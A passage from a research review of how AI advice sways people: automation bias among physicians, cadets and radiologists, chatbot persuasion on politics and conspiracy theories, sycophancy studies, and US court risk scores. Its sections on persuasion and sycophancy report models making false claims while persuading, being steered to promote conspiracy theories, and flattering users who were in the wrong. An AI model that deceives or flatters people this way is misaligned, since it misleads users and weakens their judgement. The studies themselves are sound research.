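The two studies made different comparisons, so their results don't show that training worked for the cadets and failed for the physicians. Kahn and colleagues compared people who had military and AI training with people who mostly had neither. Qazi and colleagues compared good advice with bad advice among physicians who had all taken the course. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30. The cadets still followed wrong advice about one time in twelve.

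The tasks also differed in ways that should have helped the cadets. The cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas the physicians could read ChatGPT's advice before forming their own view. Cadets could also check a one-line recommendation by looking at a wing tip, while physicians had to work through much of the case again to check a fluent but wrong diagnosis.

The cadet study also doesn't show that training caused the difference. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has little reason to stick to a first answer. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the groups differed in other ways. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar, and West Point selects its students. Kahn and colleagues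 say they can't establish the cause.

The cadets and the public changed their answers almost as often for a human analyst as for an AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. These results support the view that the risk is ordinary, because hospitals and armies have long had to cope with bad advice from colleagues. But a faulty product can mislead staff at every hospital that buys it, rather than on just one ward as a mistaken colleague would.

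### Trials in which the advice helped

In the largest trials, clinicians do better with AI. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or screening with AI support. Sánchez reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and that their reading workload was 44% lower with AI.

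If AI had also led radiologists to overlook some cancers, those would tend to surface between screening rounds. Cancers surfaced between rounds in 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result was strong enough to show that AI support was not meaningfully worse. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women were correctly cleared. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers found with AI would never have caused harm.

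Two colonoscopy trials had similar results. The software marks possible growths on the video while the doctor examines the bowel, and the usual measure of success is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. That share rose from 40.4% to 54.8% in a trial with 685 patients, and from 20.3% to 29.1% in another with 1,058. In the smaller trial most of the gain was in small adenomas, and neither trial measured how many patients later developed cancer. (Whether doctors find fewer adenomas once they go back to working without the software is a separate question.)

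These trials count as strongly as the mammography experiment against the claim that advice does not push anyone, because radiologists could not have found more cancers if they had decided exactly as they would have alone. The trials do support the claim about ordinary risk, at least for these products, because a randomised trial is one of the usual ways to test a medical technology and it worked here.

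### Good advice that people did not use

Advice can also fail because people don't take it. Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases and let half of them use GPT-4 alongside their normal reference sources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but the median score was 76% for physicians who could use it and 74% for those who couldn't. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance, although the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

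If the physicians had copied the model's answers, they would have scored about 16 points higher. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, but the trial did not test these explanations. Sánchez hypothesizes that it matters how easily a doctor can check the advice. A doctor can judge a marked spot on a scan in seconds, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one.

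Sánchez found no other randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that met his criteria, but later trials have had more favourable results for doctors using AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites one in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer, and a 2026 trial in which AI help improved diagnosis. Physicians using the model did not clearly outperform the model alone in either trial. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the 92% probably understates what a current model would score on those cases.

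The cadet study gives a much larger figure for unused advice. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. But the advice was correct in only about half of the rounds, so taken literally, the figure would mean that people rejected correct advice nine times out of ten. It seems to include people whose first answer was already right, so they had nothing to change.

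Underuse makes remedies harder to find, because anything that makes people more suspicious of advice may also lead them to reject more good advice.

### Training, warnings and incentives

Errors planted in the AI's advice still misled the physicians in Pakistan after twenty hours of training, though the training may have reduced the effect. To find out whether it did, researchers would have to give the same flawed advice to trained and untrained physicians.

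In the aircraft experiment, the researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still being tested, a label much like a warning. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for advisers labeled extensively tested, while the young members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' caution would make sense in the field, but it couldn't make them more accurate in the experiment because advisers with either label were equally likely to be wrong.

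Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested other incentives and a more vivid kind of warning on 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. With each table came a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and the worker had to mark it correct or incorrect. The researchers had in fact chosen the figures themselves. They varied three conditions at random:

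- The first three figures were either all right or all wrong.
- Some workers had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one, while others only had to reject it.
- Some workers could earn a bonus of 75 pence by finishing in the most accurate tenth.

The researchers then measured performance on the other seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure. Neither the bonus nor seeing three wrong figures in a row clearly changed how workers treated the later figures. Workers who had to supply the right figure accepted more wrong figures, presumably to save effort, but rejected fewer correct ones. They were right 68% of the time, compared with 66% for the others, and this difference disappeared in a fuller analysis.

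The workers' attitudes to AI mattered more. Some of them had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, and those with a low opinion of it caught more errors and were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more correct figures. However, more than half of the figures in the seven tables were wrong, so suspicion was bound to help. If the system were right 98% of the time, the same sceptics might do worse than people who trusted it.

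How often workers caught errors depended mostly on the kind of error. They caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for which emissions to count. One table came with a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with those rules, and only 21% of workers accepted it. No group worked without AI suggestions, so the low scores may reflect the difficulty of the tables more than deference to the AI. Either way, even a diligent reviewer is a weak safeguard if she doesn't understand the task.

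### Explanations and deciding first

The evidence on whether an AI system's explanations make its mistakes easier to spot is mostly discouraging. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), Vanderbilt University's summary of a review of 45 studies, reports that explanations can raise clinicians' trust in wrong recommendations as well as right ones.

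*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measures both effects in 46 physicians, who answered questions alone and then with a language model that cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model. The physicians also judged whether the sources supported the model's answer.

| | No supporting source | Supporting source |
|---|---|---|
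| Physician was wrong, model was right: physician switched | 34% | 77% |
| Physician was right, model was wrong: physician held firm | 92% | 35% |

Physicians were much more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether correct or incorrect, when it came with a supporting source. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of citations, because the physicians themselves decided which sources were supportive, and they may have been more inclined to call a source supportive when they already found the answer convincing.

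*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI when they made checking the answer much easier than solving the problem alone. For a maltreatment score, "three hospital visits in March" would be a better explanation than "elevated medical risk", because a caseworker can look up the visits.

*Trusting the Tool* also reports that people rely less on wrong advice if they must decide before seeing it. This is probably the most promising of the simple fixes, but it doesn't eliminate the problem. Members of the public in the aircraft experiment always answered first, and they still switched to wrong advice in 18% of the rounds where the AI was wrong. Deciding first also takes time, and it might strengthen the attachment to first ideas that Goh and colleagues suspected in their physicians. But in the 2026 trial cited in *AI Consilium*, AI improved diagnosis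 whether it gave the first opinion or the second, which is encouraging on that point.

Another option is for the system to give no advice when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (2025) reports that fewer clinicians made mistakes overall when the system did this, but they missed more patients who had the condition. As in the eye-tracking study, people may take the lack of advice as a sign that nothing is wrong.

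### Real error rates and real stakes

Researchers plant many errors because they need enough of them to measure. This makes the experiments good at showing that people can be misled, but poor at showing whether advice does more harm than good. Suppose right advice raises people's accuracy by 5 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 40. The result for 1,000 cases then depends on how often the system is wrong (the numbers are only for illustration):

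| Share of advice that is wrong | Errors prevented | Errors added | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, as in the mammography experiment | 35 | 120 | 85 more errors |
| 2% | 49 | 8 | 41 fewer errors |

People behave the same way in both rows, but advice is harmful in one and useful in the other. The harm and benefit balance out when the system is wrong about 11% of the time.

People's behaviour may change with the error rate, however. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. A caseworker who has seen 200 sound scores has less reason to question the next one. Experiments with planted errors may therefore overstate how often people receive wrong advice and understate how likely they are to follow it. In the example, even if the effect of wrong advice doubled, it would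 add only 16 errors at the 2% rate.

A net total also doesn't show who is harmed by the errors. Beck and colleagues note earlier research in which people working alone made fairly random mistakes, while people correcting a machine's suggestions made more systematic ones. If two caseworkers see the same misleading score, the second is less likely to catch the first one's mistake, and the same kind of family may be harmed each time.

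Low stakes could also distort the results. No patient depended on the radiologists' ratings in the mammography experiment, and online workers often earn more by hurrying. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did tasks from their own jobs. This is somewhat reassuring, but the survey covers few studies, and the physicians misled by ChatGPT were also experts doing a familiar kind of task.

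Sánchez considers the benefits of AI in mammography and colonoscopy demonstrated, but most of the evidence of harm preliminary. He adds that researchers usually design trials to detect benefits and rarely make them large enough to detect harm, so the lack of strong evidence of harm does not show that the AI is safe.

Records from ordinary practice avoid the artificial error rates and low stakes of experiments, but few researchers have collected them. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly labelled as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and in 10% they treated the patient unnecessarily. The software was much older than today's language models.

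*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a more recent trial with real patients, which found no such effect. The researchers looked for signs that physicians were copying the chatbot's assessments into their clinical notes. A classifier could not reliably distinguish notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, though a comparison of whole groups could miss a few patients whose physician had repeated a chatbot's mistake.

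## Experiments on how AI changes opinions and moral judgement

Researchers measure AI's influence on opinions and moral judgement as a shift in people's views. When an AI system suggests the wrong rating for a mammogram, they can compare the radiologist's answer with the truth, but they can't do that when the question is whether the death penalty should be legal or whether a man owes his sister an apology.

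A shift in opinion isn't necessarily harmful, since people also change their minds when they hear a good argument. Societies have long experience with persuasion by salesmen, lobbyists and leaflets, so to judge whether the risk from AI is ordinary, it helps to know whether a human speaker or a printed text would have changed the same people's minds as much. Only some of the experiments make that comparison.

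### Writing assistants that lean one way

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The rest had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. They could accept a suggestion word by word or keep typing. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue in favor of social media with about half of these writers and against it with the others.

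Writers with an assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue its side in any given sentence. When surveyed afterwards about their own opinion, 35% of the unaided writers said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant favoured it. The average answer moved about a fifth of a standard deviation toward the assistant's side, which is usually considered a small effect.

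Laziness doesn't explain much of this. The writers composed 63% of their sentences themselves and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the task wrote posts that leaned toward the assistant's position. The assistant's arguments don't seem to have gradually persuaded them either, because their first sentences already leaned that way. Jakesch and colleagues consider one possible explanation, that people partly infer their opinions from what they have just written.

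Most writers did not notice the assistant's slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with it said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. If the same happens at work, a caseworker who drafts her recommendation with an assistant whose suggestions favour investigation could become more convinced that the family should be investigated, without realising that the assistant had influenced her.

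The researchers used a strong slant to find out what was possible. A product can also have a slant that nobody intended. *IssueBench* (2025) tests for this with about 2.5 million realistic writing requests covering 212 political issues. On a subset of 20 issues, all the models leaned towards the same side of American opinion, so switching to a competitor's product might not give a user a different slant.

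The 2023 experiment can't show whether an article with the same arguments would have worked as well, because the comparison group wrote alone. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues addressed this in a follow-up published in March 2026. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the topics included the death penalty, standardised testing in schools and voting rights for felons. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, attitudes moved towards the assistant's side by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, and they moved even among people who accepted none of its suggestions. A fixed list of arguments had a weaker effect, so presenting the arguments in the middle of someone's own sentence made them more persuasive.

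The researchers also tried warning people that the assistant was biased, either before or after they wrote, but neither warning reduced the shift. This counts against the view that the risk is ordinary, because a warning is about the easiest of the usual remedies. Testing models for slant before release is more promising because it doesn't rely on users noticing anything, but someone would still have to decide what counts as balanced on the death penalty. Neither experiment included a human co-author with strong opinions, who might have had just as much influence.

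### Chatbots that argue about politics

The largest experiments use chatbots instructed to persuade. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues and collected nearly 77,000 responses from adults in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot for nine minutes on average, and rated their agreement again.

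After a conversation with GPT-4.5, average agreement was about 10.5 points higher than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A 200-word message written by the same model raised agreement by about 7 points, so conversation was about 50% more effective than text of that length. But a seven-turn chat usually contains far more than 200 words, so some of the advantage may come from the amount of material, and a long article would have been a fairer comparison. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, though Hackenburg and colleagues had a much larger sample than earlier studies of this question.

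When the researchers contacted participants again a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Many people fear that AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to each individual. In these experiments, giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point. Other changes made more difference:

| Change | Extra shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Information about the participant | 0.4 points |
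| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| A later version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 points |

The most persuasive models made more factual claims, but more of those claims were false. When researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue from facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims were probably a by-product rather than the cause of its persuasiveness, since telling another model to make up information didn't make that model more persuasive.

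Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. A small open model that can run on a laptop wrote at least twelve possible replies at each turn, and the second model chose among them. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o. Karnofsky's critics worried about a very capable adviser that compares possible answers by their effect on the user. This modest system compares answers that way because people set it up to. The result also means that rules for the largest developers wouldn't cover everyone who can build a persuasive chatbot.

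*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants had a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. A fourth experiment concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. The conversations changed candidate preferences more than traditional video adverts typically do, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

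The figures for adverts come from other studies, so the comparison with adverts is rougher than the one between a conversation and a written message. Lin and colleagues didn't compare the chatbot with a human campaigner. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it is unclear whether the effects would be the same in a real campaign. Still, knowing this evidently didn't protect them from being persuaded. The models also made inaccurate claims despite instructions to remain truthful, and these claims were unevenly distributed.

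### Debaters and canvassers against AI

For several years, the evidence suggested that AI persuaded people about as well as humans did. Huang and Wang's review of 121 experiments, summarised in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, found no difference between AI and humans in their effect on attitudes or behaviour, but AI was less effective at changing people's intentions. Most of the systems in those experiments were much less capable than current ones.

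*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct comparison so far between AI and human persuaders. Participants in Britain exchanged text messages about a policy with either a person or a leading AI model, without knowing which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters helped choose the issues, were paid to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

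| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In about eight hours of coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They started making more factual claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance.

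Normally the AI replied in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers then limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, those who made more claims moved opinion further.

This result supports the ordinary view to some extent. The AI seems to have won by saying more, which is an old technique, rather than through insight into people's minds that humans lack. A regulator could limit the length and speed of political messages without a scientific breakthrough, though the experiment changed both at once and so doesn't show which matters. But people use chatbots largely because they answer fast and at length, so few companies would accept such a limit voluntarily. A campaign could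 also run ten thousand copies of a model, far more than the number of world-class debaters it could hire.

Participants' sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of that partner's claims that were false. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with a change of opinion. The usual defence of advice, that users can weigh it and reject what is wrong, is weak when they can't tell which parts are wrong.

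These results show that, in text, AI already outperforms trained people at persuasion in general. That makes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion harder to rely on but doesn't refute it, because changing someone's view of a policy isn't the same as getting her to act against her own interests.

In a final experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by about 7 pence, compared with a conversation about something else. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what donations achieve, increased it by 21 pence. The experiment measured behaviour rather than opinion, but the stakes were very low, and giving an extra 21 pence to a children's charity is not against the donor's interests.

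Most of the effects faded. Among participants who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. On a new donation decision about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. A single conversation therefore has little lasting effect, but the experiments don't show what happens to someone who talks to the same chatbot every day.

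Hackenburg and colleagues point out other limits. The human persuaders were strangers to the participants, and a friend or a family doctor might be much more persuasive. Speaking face to face might also help humans, though recent studies of video make that less certain. The participants were also paid, and outside an experiment few people may want to spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a machine that disagrees with them.

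### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The same ability can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier attempts to argue people out of conspiracy theories had failed because the counterevidence was too weak or too general. For example, someone who believes the moon landing was faked may have one particular photograph in mind, and a leaflet about the space programme won't mention it.

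Costello and colleagues asked 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and the evidence that convinced them, and GPT-4 Turbo then replied to that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, so a fall of that size would take someone from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale. The researchers report that the effect was still there two months later and that it also occurred in people with deeply entrenched beliefs. Participants also became less inclined to believe conspiracy theories that the conversation hadn't mentioned. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims that were checked as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

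That accuracy is much higher than the political chatbots', and it shows that a system can persuade people without misleading them. The topic probably helped, since there are plenty of true arguments against a false conspiracy theory. The experiment didn't compare the AI with a knowledgeable person or a tailored article making the same case, so it can't show that AI was necessary. A patient expert might have done as well, but few experts have time to answer thousands of believers individually.

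Later work supports the finding that AI can change such beliefs, but shows that it can do so in both directions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Costello and others in which language models were effective at convincing people to believe conspiracy theories. The same model can do good or harm depending on its instructions, which a defender of neutrality could take as support. But the person reading the model's replies usually doesn't write those instructions and may never see them. If she comes away with a false belief, it is wrong to blame her by saying that only the user is responsible.

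### Advice that takes the user's side

The political chatbots had instructions to persuade, but most people who ask for advice use systems without such instructions. These systems can still influence them through flattery, or sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects people in personal conflicts.

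They began by measuring how often 11 leading models endorse what a user has done. One set of test cases came from a forum on the website Reddit where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers selected 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models took the writer's side in 51% of them. (Flattering replies in users' real conversations are a matter for usage records.)

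Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effect of such replies. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants exchanged eight rounds of messages about a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to either endorse or criticise their behaviour.

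People who read endorsement felt more strongly that they were in the right, by 1.5 to 2 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and by 1 point in their own. They were also less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their behaviour, by 1 to 1.5 points in the imagined disputes and half a point in their own. In messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read endorsement.

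These figures compare endorsement with criticism, not advice with no advice. The researchers had no neutral condition, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic than they would have been without advice. In the real conflicts, nobody outside the conversation had judged who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The study also measured what people intended just after the conversation, not whether they later reconciled.

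In one of the experiments, participants read identical replies, all written by AI, but the researchers told half the participants that a person had written them. Those participants trusted the supposed human author more and rated the replies more highly, although what they were told made no difference to how far endorsement changed their judgement. Telling people that advice comes from a machine is therefore unlikely to protect them. The result also suggests that a flattering reply does about as much harm whether a chatbot or a friend sends it. But chatbots flatter more often than people do. Across all the test cases, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often, and a chatbot is available at any hour. The experiment did not test advice that real people had written, or advice from someone who knew both sides of the quarrel.

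Participants often described the flattering system as "objective" or "fair". In the experiment with the two labels, endorsement had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. Believing that a system is neutral can thus increase its influence, so it is risky to tell users that it is a "neutral tool" if that isn't true.

Cheng and colleagues recommend that regulators require developers to test for sycophancy before release, and their measurements show that such tests are feasible. But companies have a commercial incentive to keep their chatbots flattering. Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the system more, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions. A company that compared two versions of a chatbot by user ratings would therefore tend to keep the more flattering one, even though flattering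 replies made participants less willing to apologise.

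## Risk scores in court and the legal status of advice

Participants in most of the experiments described so far had little at stake. American judges have used advisory scores for more than twenty years when deciding whom to jail, and researchers have compared their decisions with and without the scores.

A pretrial risk score estimates how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date or commit a new crime if released before trial. A recidivism score, which courts use at sentencing, estimates how likely a convicted person is to offend again. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, finds that these tools predict better than chance, but not by a wide margin. If one person went on to offend or miss court and another did not, pretrial tools give the first person the higher score roughly 64 to 73% of the time.

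The Public Safety Assessment, which dozens of American jurisdictions use, is a typical risk-scoring tool. Court staff or software look up a person's age and eight facts about their criminal history, then calculate two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of committing a new crime. They also calculate whether to add a warning flag for violent crime. A local formula converts these results into a recommendation, such as release without bail, and openly includes the jurisdiction's judgement about how much risk to accept. The judge may follow the recommendation, modify it or ignore it.

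### Virginia's cutoff

In 1994 Virginia lengthened sentences for violent crime and, to free up prison beds, set a goal of keeping 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. The state's sentencing commission built a points score to select them, and introduced it statewide in July 2002 for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences. The commission set the cutoff for "low risk" so that the lowest-scoring quarter fell below it. It therefore based the cutoff on a target for prison space rather than on a view about how dangerous someone must be to deserve jail.

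A prosecutor or probation officer added up the points in the defendant's risk score. If the total was below the cutoff, a tick on the cover sheet indicated a recommendation for an alternative punishment, such as probation or a shorter jail term. The judge could disregard the recommendation.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, measured the effect of the tick by comparing defendants just below the cutoff, who got it, with similar defendants just above, who did not. They found that punishments changed suddenly at the cutoff, but defendants' age, race and recent convictions did not. Missing the tick made defendants near the cutoff 6 percentage points more likely to be locked up and made their sentences about 23% longer.

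Judges still did not treat the tick as an order, following it in only 44% of cases and giving alternative punishments to 16% of the people who had no tick.

It also failed to reduce imprisonment. Stevenson and Doleac compared sentences before and after 2002, using offenders who weren't eligible for the score to allow for other changes over time. The share of eligible offenders who were incarcerated didn't change, and neither did their average sentence. Judges evidently treated a missing tick as a reason to be stricter, so harsher sentences for high scorers roughly offset lighter ones for low scorers. The study also found no reliable sign that reoffending fell.

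Sentences became shorter after Virginia introduced a separate score for sex offenders, even though its only formal effect was to raise the top of the recommended range for high scorers. People convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences fell by about 24%. Several judges suggested to the researchers that this happened because a lenient judge may face public anger if the person reoffends, and a low score gives the judge a second opinion to point to. Nobody designed the score to protect judges' careers, and an audit of its accuracy would not have uncovered that use.

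Judges resisted the nonviolent score most where it conflicted with their idea of justice. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, while five or more previous incarcerations added only nine. Young people do reoffend more, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. After the score was introduced, the likelihood of incarceration for defendants under 23 rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, it rose by 15. Judges' discretion spared many young defendants, but it probably also reduced the drop in crime that the score's supporters had hoped for.

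That reduction was supposed to be large. Economists had calculated that crime could fall by up to 24%, without any increase in the jail population, if an algorithm replaced judges in deciding who waited for trial in jail. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, the published version of the Virginia study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strictly following the score would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened sentences for young defendants. Both effects were smaller because judges kept the final decision.

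Across the state, the racial gap in sentences did not measurably change. But among the half of judges who responded most to the cutoff, Black defendants' sentences grew by about 17% relative to white defendants'. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more willing to excuse a high score when the defendant was white.

The score's influence also faded. The jump at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of low scorers who avoided jail or prison fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% later. These figures come from the 2019 version of the study, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite the 2024 version for the decline. Judges may have decided that the score wasn't useful (one Virginia judge told interviewers, "I also don't go to psychics"), or the novelty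 may have worn off.

### Kentucky and Pennsylvania

Kentucky introduced a risk score to help more people go home before trial. The economist Alex Albright found that judges there overrode recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, as Pruss (2023) reports in *Ghosting the Machine*. Releases did not increase overall, and the racial gap widened.

Stevenson and Doleac attribute the wider gap largely to regional differences in how far judges adopted the score, so it could have widened even if each judge treated Black and white defendants alike. Suppose two counties have equal numbers of defendants and both release 50% of them. In one county 80% of defendants are white, and in the other 80% are Black. Judges in the first county start following the recommendations and release 70% of defendants, while judges in the second still release 50%. Across both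 counties, 66% of white defendants are now released but only 54% of Black defendants are, although each county treats the two groups alike. An auditor who checked only the formula would miss this gap, because it comes from differences in which judges use the score.

Judges in Pennsylvania hardly used the sentencing risk score that the state introduced in 2020. Pruss interviewed 23 people there, including 15 criminal judges, and judges called the tool "useless", "boring" and "a non-thing". She gives three organisational reasons for the neglect and does not think distrust of algorithms explains it, because even strong supporters of risk scores in general criticised this one.

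One reason is that the state's sentencing commission had removed most of what the tool showed judges. An early version displayed a defendant's score and how it compared with other people's. After receiving more than 100 public comments, most of them hostile, the commission cut the display down to a small box. The box read "Additional Information" for someone at low or high risk and "NA" for anyone else. "Additional Information" was a suggestion that the judge find out more, usually by ordering a report on the defendant's background. The second reason is that counties already had their own habits about when to order these reports. The third is that communication with judges about the tool was poor.

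The commission's own early analysis also found no effect on sentences. Pruss had approached 86 judges, and those who agreed to talk probably knew more about risk scores than most, so the others may have paid even less attention to them. Her study is good evidence that a court can adopt an advisory system without changing, but not that judges can resist a vivid score, because these judges never saw one.

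### Two randomised trials

None of these states gave scores to judges at random, so other changes might explain some of the results. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that avoided this problem. A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the judge received the Public Safety Assessment only for even-numbered cases.

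The early results covered 1,891 people and seemed to show no effect. The judge released 74.4% of people without cash bail when the score was available and 74.8% when it was not. But Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, also report the recommendation in each case, including those where the judge never saw it. Their counts give the following rates of cash bail:

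| Recommendation | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Release without bail | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |

The recommendations moved some decisions towards release and others towards bail, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Similar opposing shifts in Virginia had not shown up in the state's totals. Overall, the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 70% of cases without the score and 76% with it, a statistically significant difference.

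These figures also show why compliance rates can mislead. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who received the assessment followed it 70% of the time. In the counts from Ben-Michael and colleagues, however, the judge agreed with 70% of the recommendations without seeing them. Seeing the score raised agreement by only about six percentage points, so most of what looks like compliance was the judge and the formula reaching the same answer separately.

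Despite the extra agreement, judges made mistakes at the same rate with and without the score. Ben-Michael and colleagues define a mistake as imposing bail on someone who would have caused no trouble if released, or releasing someone who then did. Automatically following every recommendation would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, at least for missed court dates and violent crime, mainly because it would have led to more unnecessary bail.

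A larger trial in Utah found a bigger effect. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 cases from four counties, where judges made the first decision about bail from a written file, without a hearing. It reports that judges released about 18% of people without bail when they had no score and 24% when they had one. But judges often disagreed with the assessment. Even when they saw its recommendation to release someone, they set bail in 72% of cases, compared with 80% when they had not seen it.

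Courts in Wisconsin and Utah used the same Public Safety Assessment, with local formulas for turning scores into recommendations. The recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions in Wisconsin and much more lenient than the judges' decisions in Utah. Nobody could have predicted from the scores alone whether introducing them would send more or fewer people to jail.

Whether the Utah judges' decisions improved depends partly on how bad one thinks cash bail is. Imai and colleagues compare decisions with and without the score under many different weightings of crime and bail. The more harm they attribute to bail, the more often the decisions made with the score are better. They also point out that a risk score estimates only what will happen if the judge does not intervene. Suppose two people each have a 30% chance of committing a crime if released without bail. Bail would lower the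 first person's chance to 10% but would not change the second's. They get the same score, although bail would protect the public only from the first.

### Influence on judges who resist

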